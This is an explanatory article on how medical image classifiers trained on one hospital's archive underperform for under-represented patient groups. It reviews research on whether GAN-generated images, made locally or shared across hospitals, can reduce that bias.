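# Correcting subgroup bias in single-site medical image classifiers with GAN-generated images from other hospitals

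## What goes wrong when a classifier learns from one hospital's patients?

A medical image classifier is a program that scores how likely an image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, is to show a given disease. Nearly all are now neural networks. Developers collect thousands of images with known diagnoses, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its scores closely match those diagnoses.

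Training images often come from a single hospital's archive, which reflects the patients who go there. A skin clinic in a district of mostly light-skinned people has few photographs of lesions on dark skin. Classifiers trained on such archives tend to work worse for the patients missing from them, a problem researchers call representation bias. The *biased site* is the hospital whose training images over-represent one group. A *subgroup* is a set of patients or images within a class (such as the diseased) that share a trait such as skin tone, sex, age or lesion type.

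Other hospitals may have many images of the kind the biased site lacks. Researchers have built systems that let the biased site obtain artificial images modelled on those from these *helping sites*, without receiving any real ones. How well this corrects the classifier depends on what caused its bias.

Patient populations can differ widely between hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used six public collections of chest X-rays. People over 80 make up 22.6% of the collection from Alicante, Spain, and 0.9% of the one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. Black patients make up 15.6% of a Boston collection and 5.4% of one from Stanford.

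### How a good overall score hides a bad one

The classifier gives each image a score and labels the image diseased if the score is above a chosen threshold. *Accuracy* is the share of all images that it labels correctly. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased images that it labels diseased, and *specificity* is the share of healthy images that it labels healthy. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

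Developers often report each of these as one number for the whole test set, which can hide poor performance on a small subgroup. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 test images come from group A, and the classifier gets 90% of them right. The other 50 come from group B, and it gets 60% of those right. That makes 855 + 30 = 885 correct answers, or 88.5% overall. If the classifier did as well on B as on A, the overall figure would be 90%, so the 30-point gap between the groups lowers it by only 1.5 points.

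The same arithmetic applies during training. Training minimises the loss, which is normally an average over all training images, so a group that supplies 5% of the images carries 5% of the weight. If each image is a point, the classifier is a boundary between "diseased" and "healthy" points. If the disease looks the same in both groups, one boundary works for both and B's rarity does little harm. If it looks different, as inflammation does on light and dark skin, the best boundary for A is not the best one for B. Shifting the boundary to gain 10 points of accuracy in B adds half a point overall, so the shift raises overall accuracy only if A loses less than about 0.53 points. Otherwise the boundary stays where A's images put it. A large network can in principle bend its boundary around B's images without affecting A, but with only fifty examples from B, the bend is likely to fit those images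 and not the next patient from B.

Overall accuracy can rise even while a classifier gets worse for one group. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, generated 2,002 artificial brain scans, half of them with a simulated disease, so that they knew exactly what the data contained. In one version they added an unrelated deformation to 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones. A network trained without the deformation reached 84.8% accuracy, with nearly equal sensitivity for the scans assigned to receive it and the rest. With the deformation present, accuracy rose to 87.7%. Sensitivity reached 93.9% for diseased scans with the deformation but fell from 86.5% to 73.5% for those without it. The two groups were almost the same size, but the deformation was more common in diseased scans, and the network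 very likely used it as a shortcut, which is a feature that helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data without being part of the disease.

### Too few images, or different images

A classifier can perform poorly on a subgroup for two reasons that are easily confused. The hospital's archive may hold too few images of the group, or the group's images may come from a different scanner, camera or protocol than the training images. In the second case, results get worse even for patients just like those in the training set. Adding training images of dark skin, for example, doesn't help the classifier handle an unfamiliar camera.

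The best-known study of under-representation in training data concerns sex. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) built training sets from the NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 diseases, with women supplying 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images. They kept the number of cases of each disease equal between the sexes, repeated the experiment over 20 random splits, and measured AUC for men and women separately. The classifiers did worse on each sex when the training set left it out. Even at a 25/75 mix, the average AUC for the under-represented sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. A balanced set served each sex about as well as a set made up of that sex alone, so beyond some sufficient share, more images of the same group brought no measurable gain.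 The pattern held in the Stanford collection, CheXpert, and with two other network designs.

The evidence for race is weaker. In *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on X-rays. Its AUC was lowest for the smallest racial category, "other races", which had 9,191 images compared with 38,457 from white patients, although the disease was about equally common in both groups (40.5% and 37.3%). However, the researchers did not vary the size of the category, and it combines quite different people.

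Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reanalyzed the NIH and Stanford X-rays and found that sex imbalance in the training data could not fully explain the gap between men and women. Some patients in these collections have more than a hundred images, so they kept one per patient, preferring images with a disease label, and trained on sets with 0, 50 or 100% women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH data, the classifier did better on men even when it had trained only on women. In the Stanford data the order was reversed. When they tested pneumothorax classifiers across the two collections, large gaps between men and women appeared only on NIH images, whichever collection the classifier had trained on. Cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, to test whether breast tissue obscured the lungs, did not close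 the gap. They concluded that much of the difference comes from something specific to each dataset, possibly label errors or recording quality, but they could not identify it.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose that a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the network represents the group's images differently from everyone else's. They first trained networks on a random sample of a dataset, then continued training on sets of fixed size, varying a subgroup's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. An X-ray classifier for fluid around the lungs was as accurate on older patients without any images of them in this second stage as with them. A skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the second stage left that source out. The researchers also prove a limited version of their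 explanation. Let ε be the largest distance between two groups' internal representations, for patients with the same diagnosis, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If developers retrain only the network's last layer, changing the group mix can shift a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it shifts overall accuracy.

Alloula and colleagues found that imaging properties, such as the X-ray view or the source of the images, generally separated groups more than age, sex or ethnicity did. Balancing the training data of two large radiology models by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. The small effect of sex seems to conflict with the result from Larrazabal and colleagues, but the experiments differ. Alloula and colleagues mostly adjusted only the last layer of a network already trained on a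 mixed sample, which is a weak test of how much the training mix matters. When they trained whole networks, the effect of a group's share on the loss was up to ten times steeper. A hospital that builds a classifier from its own archive is closer to the whole-network experiments.

A classifier can perform much worse on images from different cameras. The 2026 article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease with a validated sensitivity of 87%. In public clinics in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity was as low as 14%, partly because routine screening there used cameras that photograph the eye without dilating the pupil. These cameras produced poorer images than those used in the validation.

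### What happens between hospitals

To study what happens when a classifier is moved to another hospital, Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays for four diagnostic tasks. They compared how often the networks missed disease in different groups of patients. The difference reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. These two groups make up similar shares of the Boston images (13.8% and 15.1%), so a shortage of one is unlikely to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues point to shortcuts instead, because networks whose internal features carried more information about age tended to have larger age gaps. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the effect Stanley and colleagues produced deliberately.

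A classifier that treats groups equally at the hospital where it was trained may also stop doing so elsewhere. One network, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without any disease, wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as disease-free at almost the same rate there (a difference of 0.1 percentage points, not significant). On the Boston images, this error rate was 3.2 points higher for women, having risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. In five of 16 combinations of task and patient trait, equal treatment at the training hospital was negatively related to equal treatment elsewhere.

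Pathology classifiers, which read microscope slides of tissue, have similar problems. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* describes a 2024 study that trained models on slides mainly from white patients and tested them on more than 4,300 patients. The models performed better on white patients than on Black patients, by 3.7% in distinguishing breast cancer subtypes, 10.9% in distinguishing lung cancer subtypes and 16% in predicting a mutation in brain tumours. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* reports on a later Harvard study of four models and 20 cancer types, which found gaps in performance between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. Small samples were one cause, but some gaps remained where the groups had comparable numbers of slides. The researchers attributed these to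 differences in how common a cancer is in each group and to molecular differences in the tissue.

### Why hospitals rarely pool their images

A hospital can't freely copy the images it lacks from a hospital that has them, because medical images are patient records. Privacy laws, notably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), restrict how hospitals may share them. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 article, presents federated learning as a way to train across institutions within those laws. Each hospital trains the model on its own images and shares only the model updates. Lin and colleagues suggest generated images as another option, which could be faster and cheaper than collecting real ones, but they warn that careless use could create new disparities. Generated images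 also carry privacy risks, because attackers can sometimes work out whose images were used to train a model.

Pooling data from several hospitals would not remove the differences between them either. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied a shared archive of cancer slides from many hospitals, covering more than 3,000 patients. The features that networks are commonly trained to predict from these slides, such as survival and mutations, varied substantially between hospitals. A network that learns to recognize a hospital's slides by their appearance can therefore predict these features from the hospital rather than from the disease.

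### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the technique that lets a computer produce new images resembling a given collection. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The *discriminator*, D, takes an image x and returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is a real image from the collection. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two networks, and both work on a single quantity, V, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

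$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The first term averages over real images and is high when the discriminator gives them a high probability of being real. The second averages over generated images and is high when the discriminator gives them a low probability of being real. The generator affects only the second term, and can lower it only by making images that the discriminator rates as real. The generator never receives real images, only a signal, passed back through the discriminator, about which changes to its output would raise the rating.

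Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited network capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, the generator's images eventually match the distribution of the training images exactly, and the discriminator returns ½ for every image. Real training falls short of this. Early on, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude images so confidently that the formula gives the generator almost nothing to learn from, so the generator trains to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. If the generator trains too long between discriminator updates, it can also collapse and produce a few images over and over.

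Even a GAN that perfectly learns the distribution of a biased site's images is a problem, because it also reproduces their imbalance. If 95% of the site's images are from group A, such a GAN will produce about 950 images of group A in every 1,000.

Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, found a way to control which class of image a GAN generates. They give both the generator and the discriminator a label y, such as a diagnosis, as an extra input. The formula stays the same except that D(x) becomes D(x|y) and G(z) becomes G(z|y). The discriminator now rates whether an image is real given its label, so a convincing image of the wrong class should score badly. They tested the method by generating chosen handwritten digits, and it did worse than the ordinary GAN by the measure they used. They presented it as a proof of concept.

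A conditional GAN's label can name a subgroup as well as a disease, so a hospital could generate a thousand images of diseased patients from group B to balance the group counts in its training set. But the generator would have learned what those patients look like from the same images that were too few for the classifier.

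## Can the hospital fix the imbalance with a GAN trained on its own images?

A GAN trained only on the biased site's own archive, a *local GAN*, mostly can't fix the imbalance. It has no outside information about patients the site has rarely seen, and it often produces rare cases even less frequently than they appear in the archive. The best evidence for a local fix comes from researchers who edited a GAN's images to combine a trait from one set of patients with a disease from another.

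### More images, no more information

The first obstacle is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be the patients the classifier should serve, D the hospital's archive and Z the finished classifier. If the hospital computes Z from D alone, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A local GAN is just an extra step between D and Z, so it can't raise the ceiling. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, the random numbers used along the way don't raise it either, because they carry no information about X. Only a signal from outside the archive can.

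Suppose a skin clinic has twenty photographs of melanoma on dark skin and uses its GAN to generate a thousand images from them. If none of the twenty shows a melanoma on the sole of the foot, the GAN can't learn what one looks like there.

A GAN trained only on the hospital's own images can't add information to them, but it might still improve accuracy, because classifiers rarely use everything in their training images. Traditional augmentation, which adds flipped, rotated or cropped copies of real images, helps for the same reason. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026), which studies time series, not images, describes a trade-off in which the generator smooths out the random quirks of a small sample but adds systematic errors of its own. Drawing more synthetic data removes sampling noise but not the generator's errors, so the benefit levels off.

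Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, put a bound on that cost. They use the total variation distance between the real distribution P and the generated distribution G, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and G assign to the same set of images. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For any classifier f, the error rates R on real and generated images satisfy

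$$|R_P(f) - R_G(f)| \le d_{TV}(P,G)$$

A small distance therefore guarantees that overall performance is similar on generated and real images, but it guarantees much less for a small subgroup. If 5% of the real images come from group B and the generator replaces all of them with images of group A, the distance is only 0.05.

Kua and Song also trained four classifier designs on six image collections, adding between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images for each real one. Two of the collections were medical, including a skin lesion set with 6,306 training images and only 72 in the rarest class. Their four generators were not GANs, but each learned only from the classifier's own training images. Overall accuracy rose in some settings and fell in others. Traditional augmentation matched most of the largest gains without training a generator.

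Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2021) ran a more direct test of GANs on medical images in *GAN-Based Data Augmentation and Anonymization for Skin-Lesion Analysis*. They trained a classifier to separate melanoma from benign lesions on 14,805 real images, then added images from four kinds of GAN. In some runs they added more malignant images than benign ones to correct the class imbalance. They repeated every setting ten times and measured AUC on five test sets. On the three sets of dermoscopic images (taken through a skin magnifier, like the training images), no setting significantly improved AUC, and results tended to get worse as they added more synthetic images. Most settings helped on one set of ordinary clinical photographs, but a second such set did not confirm this.

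In another experiment, they trained the classifier on as little as a sixteenth of the real images and added images from a GAN trained on all 14,805. Even this didn't improve results on dermoscopic images. The GAN was trained on far more lesions than the classifier, so a shortage of information can't be the whole explanation here. The generated images evidently didn't carry over the information the classifier needed.

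These results conflict with much of the earlier literature. Bissoto and colleagues reviewed 18 medical studies. Most reported gains, such as 7.1 points of accuracy on a set of 182 liver scans. They suspect that flaws in experimental design explain much of the difference. Some researchers had tuned the GAN-assisted classifier on the test set, tuned it more thoroughly than the baseline, or run each experiment only once. *GANs for Medical Image Synthesis* (2021), which covers three medical datasets, reports that GANs were not always a reliable source of data, even when their images were nearly indistinguishable from real ones.

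### Why rare cases disappear

In practice, GANs often exaggerate the archive's imbalance. Training images usually fall into clusters of similar images, called modes. In *mode collapse*, the generator covers only some modes, and it can leave out a small one while still producing varied, convincing images.

The training procedure does little to prevent this. Suppose again that group B supplies 5% of the archive and the generator makes only group A. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible discriminator calculates the probability that an image is real as its frequency among real images divided by the sum of its frequencies among real and generated images. For group A that gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 1), or about 0.487. A perfect generator would get 0.5, so leaving out group B barely lowers the generator's score. The discriminator can also learn that every image of group B is real, but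 the generator learns only from the ratings of its own images, and none of those resemble group B.

Two early studies of face photographs showed that a GAN can shrink a minority's share of the images as well as copy it. For *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on 17,245 portraits of engineering professors at US universities and asked people recruited online to judge samples. They judged 24% of the real faces to be non-white, compared with 1.3% (two of 150) of the faces from DCGAN, a simple and widely used design, and 11.3% of those from ProGAN, a more advanced one. The share of faces with mostly feminine features fell from 20% to 6.7% with DCGAN, while ProGAN showed no comparable drop. An earlier study by Jain, Manikonda and colleagues (2018), *Imagining an Engineer*, found the same pattern with DCGAN and warned against relying on GANs to add medical data.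 These GANs are old now, and better designs shrink minorities less.

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, looked for the same effect in medical images. They trained a later GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, on 30,118 skin lesion images, both as a conditional model that takes the diagnosis as an input and as separate models for malignant and benign lesions. They then checked 6,000 real and generated images by hand for artefacts such as rulers, hair and the dark frames that some cameras leave around the picture.

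Frames appeared on 251 in 1,000 real malignant images, compared with 365 in 1,000 from the conditional GAN and 381 from the malignant-only GAN. Rulers fell from 287 to 110 and 41 respectively, and short, shaved hair fell from 51 to 8 and 16. Some of the rarest artefacts, such as dust and written dates, never appeared on the generated images. Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify strong patterns and weaken rare ones.

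The loss of benign lesions with large black frames is closer to the problem of a missing subgroup. Frames were rare on real benign images (57 in 1,000). The frames the GANs generated on benign images were all faint, and the annotators found no benign lesion with a large black one. Training on these images would make a classifier more likely to treat a black frame as a sign of cancer. The study did not count images by skin tone, but GAN training doesn't distinguish a rare artefact from a rare kind of patient, so a rare patient group could be lost in the same way.

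The classifier, however, relied less on frames after Mikołajczyk and colleagues added 15,000 images from the malignant-only GAN to the real training set. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, stayed about level (92.0% before, 91.5% after). When they pasted frames onto the 7,530 test images, an average of 129 diagnoses changed for the classifier trained only on real images, and 59 for the one with added images. One possible reason for this improvement is that the GAN also made about twice as many malignant images with no artefacts (289 in 1,000, against 141 among real ones). But with images from the conditional GAN, the average rose to 223. The researchers tried several ways of mixing real and synthetic images, and only the malignant-only mix did not make the classifier more vulnerable to artefacts overall.

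GANs do worst on small groups because they need many training examples. Cagas, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Imaging Complexity and its Effects on GAN Performance*, trained two GANs on several medical datasets and found that performance generally improved with more training images and fell as the images became more complex.

The clearest measurement of harm from GAN images at very small training sizes comes from Gupta and Brown's *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), which used photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. They cut three breeds to 20 training images each and five to 50, and left about 155 for each of the others. For every reduced breed, they trained a separate FastGAN, a design meant for small datasets, and added 500 of its images to the training set. Without added images, the classifier was 12.8 percentage points less accurate on the reduced breeds than on the rest.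 With the FastGAN images, the gap widened to 15.4 points, a statistically significant change over three training runs. In one run, accuracy on the Birman cat, one of the 20-image breeds, fell from 47.5% to 30.0%, which is seven more errors on about 40 test images.

Gupta and Brown compared the generated images with the real photographs using the features the classifier extracts. For breeds with 20 images, the FastGAN output formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs, which is what mode collapse would produce. The effect was weaker for breeds with 50. They suggest that GANs become harmful between 20 and 50 images per class, but treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only those two sizes and only on pets.

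Gupta and Brown also tried a *diffusion model*, a newer kind of generator that learns to turn noise into images step by step. It gave the smallest gap, 11.1 points, but the improvement over the baseline was not significant. The model, Stable Diffusion, had already been trained on a huge outside collection of images before they adapted it to each breed. Although the experiment resembles a hospital's situation of scarce data, any benefit could come partly from that earlier training, so the result is weak evidence of what a generator trained only on a hospital's own images could do. Traditional augmentation also widened the gap, to 14.8 points, though less consistently.

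### Combining what the hospital has seen separately

A hospital may have many images of a disease in light-skinned patients and many of healthy dark-skinned patients, but none of the disease in dark-skinned patients. Burlina, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing AI Bias in Retinal Disease Diagnostics*, deliberately recreated this situation with a public collection of 88,692 photographs of the retina. The task was to recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, that was serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist. They trained their baseline classifier on 5,330 healthy retinas from each skin-tone group and 10,660 diseased retinas from lighter-skinned people, with no diseased retinas from darker-skinned people.

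Burlina and colleagues then trained a GAN called StyleGAN on the same images. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into another list of numbers, w, which controls what the image looks like. The researchers generated about 120,000 retinas and kept the w behind each one. They trained a small network to read w and estimate the probability, y(w), that the retina belonged to a darker-skinned person. Finally, they selected 10,660 generated retinas that the baseline classifier judged to be diseased and changed each w in small steps:

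$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \, \nabla_w J(y(w_k), 1)$$

Here J is the squared difference between y(w) and 1, and η sets the step size. Each step moves w in the direction that most increases the estimated probability. The edited retina should look darker but keep its signs of disease, although the formula has no term that holds those signs fixed. To reduce the risk of changing them, the researchers trained the small network only on retinas judged healthy, and they show example pairs in which the signs of disease remain after editing. In a second version, they instead started from generated retinas of darker-skinned people and added signs of disease.

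They tested each classifier on 400 real images, 100 for each combination of skin tone and diagnosis. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training images | Lighter-skinned people | Darker-skinned people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 73.0 (66.9 to 79.2) | 60.5 (53.7 to 67.3) | 12.5 (3.4 to 21.7) |
| Plus diseased retinas edited to look darker | 78.5 (72.8 to 84.2) | 71.0 (64.7 to 77.3) | 7.5 (−1.0 to 16.0) |
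| Plus darker retinas edited to look diseased | 72.0 (65.8 to 78.2) | 71.5 (65.2 to 77.8) | 0.5 (−8.3 to 9.3) |

The baseline detected 85% of diseased retinas in lighter-skinned people and 35% in darker-skinned people. Its training data included no dark retinas with the disease, so it had probably learned to treat darkness as a sign of health. With the edited images, sensitivity for darker-skinned people rose to 56% in the first version and 58% in the second, while specificity stayed at about 86%. Sensitivity for lighter-skinned people fell to 74% and 78%.

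The intervals for darker-skinned people before and after editing overlap slightly, but a larger test supports the gain. On 6,291 further real images of diseased retinas from darker-skinned people, sensitivity rose from 38.5% to 52.6% and 49.8% with the two improved classifiers, with intervals of just over one percentage point either way. Both classifiers still missed the disease in about half of these images.

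Some of the gain may not come from the editing. Burlina and colleagues also included every healthy image twice in the new training sets, to balance healthy and diseased retinas, and they did not report a classifier with that change alone. The skin-tone labels are also uncertain, because the collection did not record skin tone. One clinician inferred it in 1,555 images from the retina's pigmentation, its blood vessels and the size of the optic disc. A network then labelled the rest, and its labels matched the clinician's on 89% of held-out images. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, class the study as preliminary technical evidence, noting that its imbalance was artificial and that the result was not confirmed in an independent group of patients.

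Still, the method can supply something that resampling cannot. A GAN that copies the archive faithfully will never produce a diseased dark retina, because the archive has none. Editing adds an assumption: that going from a lighter to a darker retina changes the image in the same way whether or not the eye is diseased. If that is true, the three combinations the hospital has seen determine the fourth. In the simplest version,

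$$w_{\text{dark, diseased}} \approx w_{\text{light, diseased}} + (w_{\text{dark, healthy}} - w_{\text{light, healthy}})$$

Burlina and colleagues followed a curved path instead of this straight line, but they relied on the same assumption. The data processing inequality still holds, because the assumption and the clinician's labels add outside information, which can raise the limit on what a classifier can learn.

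The assumption fails when a disease looks different in different groups. Burlina and colleagues give the example of polypoidal choroidal vasculopathy, a disease of the blood vessels beneath the retina, which may present differently in people of Asian, European and African descent. Inflammation also looks different on light and dark skin. The editing can also capture only part of a trait. In Burlina and colleagues' examples, it mostly changed pigmentation and did little to the vessels or optic disc, which also differ on average between the groups.

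The archive must also contain the trait somewhere. Burlina and colleagues had 5,330 healthy retinas from darker-skinned people for their GAN to learn from, but a clinic with almost no dark-skinned patients would have almost none to recombine. A hospital also can't use its own archive to check whether the edited images are right, because that takes real images of the missing cases. Burlina and colleagues had some only because they had held them back from training themselves, while a real biased site would have to get them from another hospital.

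## How can hospitals share generated images, and are patients protected?

A biased site can obtain generated images of its missing cases from other hospitals in three main ways. Each hospital can train its own generator and send out only synthetic images. A central server can train a single generator while each hospital keeps its real images and a discriminator that scores the generator's output. Or each hospital can train a complete GAN and send the networks to a server, which averages them. Real images stay at the hospital in all three cases, but the synthetic images, discriminator feedback and trained networks that leave it differ in how much they reveal about individual patients.

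### Each hospital sends synthetic images

In the simplest arrangement, a hospital shares only synthetic images and their labels. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, DuMont Schütte, Hetzel and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse classifiers perform when trained on such images instead of real ones. Using 117,168 chest X-rays and 173,271 brain CT images, they trained GANs and generated a synthetic version of each training set with the same mix of diagnoses. They then trained one classifier on the real set and another on the synthetic set, and tested both on real images. At resolutions up to 128 × 128 pixels, the classifier trained on images from their best GAN had an average AUC 0.021 lower on the X-rays and 0.065 lower on the brain scans. With an older GAN design, both gaps were more than twice as large.

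The result depends on how many images the hospital has of each kind. In tests with tiny images (32 × 32 pixels), classifiers trained on real and on synthetic images both performed steadily as long as each combination of diagnoses had at least about 3,000 training images, and got substantially worse between 3,000 and 1,500. With only 100 brain images per combination, the classifier trained on synthetic images did as well as the one trained on real images. But the GAN's images had become much less realistic, and the classifier did considerably better on synthetic test images than on real ones. DuMont Schütte and colleagues believe the generator had started marking each diagnosis with features that real scans don't have, which they call label overfitting. They advise leaving rare findings out of GAN training when performance matters most. A helping site therefore needs many images of the missing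 cases, and having a few more than the biased site isn't enough.

Hospitals can also pass synthetic images directly to one another. In *Experience Replay as an Effective Strategy for Optimizing Decentralized Federated Learning*, Pennisi, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues describe a system in which each hospital trains a GAN and a classifier, then sends the classifier and 512 synthetic images to another, randomly chosen hospital. The receiving hospital trains that classifier further on equal numbers of its own real images and the synthetic ones, so that it keeps what it learned before. The hospital then passes the classifier on with synthetic images of its own.

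They tested the system on tuberculosis, using 662 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and 138 from Montgomery County in the US. Without any exchange, the Shenzhen classifier was 82.3% accurate on its own hospital's patients and the Montgomery classifier 90.0%, but the reported averages imply that each was only 50% accurate on the other hospital's patients, which is no better than guessing. After the exchange, the two classifiers averaged 80.5% on the Shenzhen images and 85.7% on the Montgomery ones. When the hospitals exchanged classifiers without synthetic images, these averages were 70.6% and 80.3%, so the synthetic images contributed to the improvement. The exchange lowered each classifier's accuracy on its own hospital's patients by two to three points, but the Montgomery test set had only about 30 images, so a single image changes accuracy there by about three points.

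Both hospitals' classifiers improved on the kind of patient missing from their own data. But the two hospitals also used different X-ray machines, so the experiment can't show whether the classifiers got better at handling unfamiliar patients or unfamiliar equipment. Synthetic images were a poor substitute for real ones in a second task, recognising melanoma, where a classifier trained only on synthetic images pooled from three sources averaged 61.0% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for one trained on the pooled real images.

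### One generator, with a discriminator in every hospital

Chang, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Synthetic Learning*, split a GAN between a server and the hospitals. Their system, AsynDGAN, works on annotated scans. A hospital sends the server an annotation from one of its real scans, such as the outline of a tumour. The server's generator makes an image to fit that outline and returns it. The hospital's discriminator, trained against its real images, rates the result, and the hospital sends back a gradient, which is a list of how each pixel should change to look more real. The server combines the gradients from all the hospitals and updates the generator. If x is an image and y its annotation, the networks train on

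$$\min_G \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_j \Big( \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim S_j}[\log D_j(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S_j}[\log(1 - D_j(G(y)|y))] \Big)$$

where S_j is hospital j's archive, D_j is the discriminator that stays there, and π_j is the weight that hospital carries. This is the conditional GAN formula from the first section, added up over hospitals. The generator gets its randomness from inside the network, by switching some of its units off at random, instead of from a list of random numbers z. In theory, with perfect discriminators, it ends up matching the hospitals' combined images. If one hospital drops out, the generator loses all information about the kinds of image that only that hospital had.

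Chang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Mining multi-center heterogeneous medical data with distributed synthetic learning*, extended this system and tested it on segmentation, the task of tracing the outline of an organ or tumour. They trained a segmentation network on synthetic images alone and measured its performance on real scans with the *Dice score*, which is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. One experiment used heart CT scans from three public collections, with 78 patients for training and 54 for testing. The other used MRI scans of brain tumours, with 168 patients for training and 42 for testing. Chang and colleagues divided the 168 training patients among three simulated sites of 85, 69 and 14.

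| Training images | Heart CT (Dice) | Brain MRI (Dice) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images from all three sites, pooled | 0.906 | 0.862 |
| Real images from one site only | 0.675, 0.831, 0.838 | 0.765, 0.801, 0.823 |
| Synthetic images, Distributed Synthetic Learning | 0.864 | 0.829 |
| Synthetic images, AsynDGAN | 0.853 | 0.802 |
| Synthetic images, GAN with averaged weights | 0.709 | 0.736 |

On the heart scans, the model trained on synthetic images scored higher than models trained on any single site's real images, but lower than the model trained on the pooled real images. Its lead over the best single site was small compared with the variation between test patients, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.09. Its outlines were also rougher than one would expect from the Dice score. Chang and colleagues measured how far the predicted boundary strayed from the true one, ignoring the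 worst 5% of points. This distance was 13.2 mm with synthetic images, about the same as with the best single site (13.8 mm) and nearly twice that with pooled real images (6.9 mm).

Of the three sites, the one with 14 brain patients most resembles a hospital that lacks data. When Chang and colleagues added synthetic images to its real ones, its Dice score rose from 0.765 to 0.824. Synthetic images alone scored 0.829, so the gain came from what the generator had learned at all three sites, and adding the small site's own scans brought no measurable improvement. The small site's boundary error got slightly worse, from 15.6 to 17.8 mm. Synthetic images also raised the Dice scores of the two larger sites, by 0.03 to 0.04.

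In another test, the researchers removed a different type of MRI scan from each site, so no site had all four types. The generator could still learn every type because at least two sites had each one. A segmentation network trained on its images scored 0.795, compared with 0.829 when no scans were missing. An ordinary federated network, trained on the real scans with blank images in place of the missing ones, scored 0.353. The blank images put that network at a severe disadvantage, but the test does show that a generator can supply a type of scan that a hospital has never held.

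None of these experiments tested subgroup bias. Their scores are averages over all test patients, with no breakdown by sex, age or any other trait. Hospitals also can't request images of a particular patient group, such as older women, because the outline given to the generator specifies only where the tumour is. They would have to add age and sex as inputs. Chang and colleagues also weight each hospital by its number of images, so a group that is rare across all the hospitals has little influence on the generator.

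With this method, more information leaves the hospital than when it sends only finished synthetic images, because the server receives annotations of real patients' scans and a stream of gradients. In the 2023 version, the server also receives summary statistics of each hospital's image features to pick the best version of the generator.

### Averaging the networks

Hospitals can also train a GAN with federated learning, sharing its weights (the networks' internal numbers). Kamran, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *FedGAN*, divided about 10,000 retinal photographs among three to ten simulated clinics so that each clinic had mainly certain grades of diabetic retinopathy. Each clinic trained its own copy of the generator and discriminator. A server then averaged the weights, giving more influence to clinics with more images, and sent the average back for another round of training.

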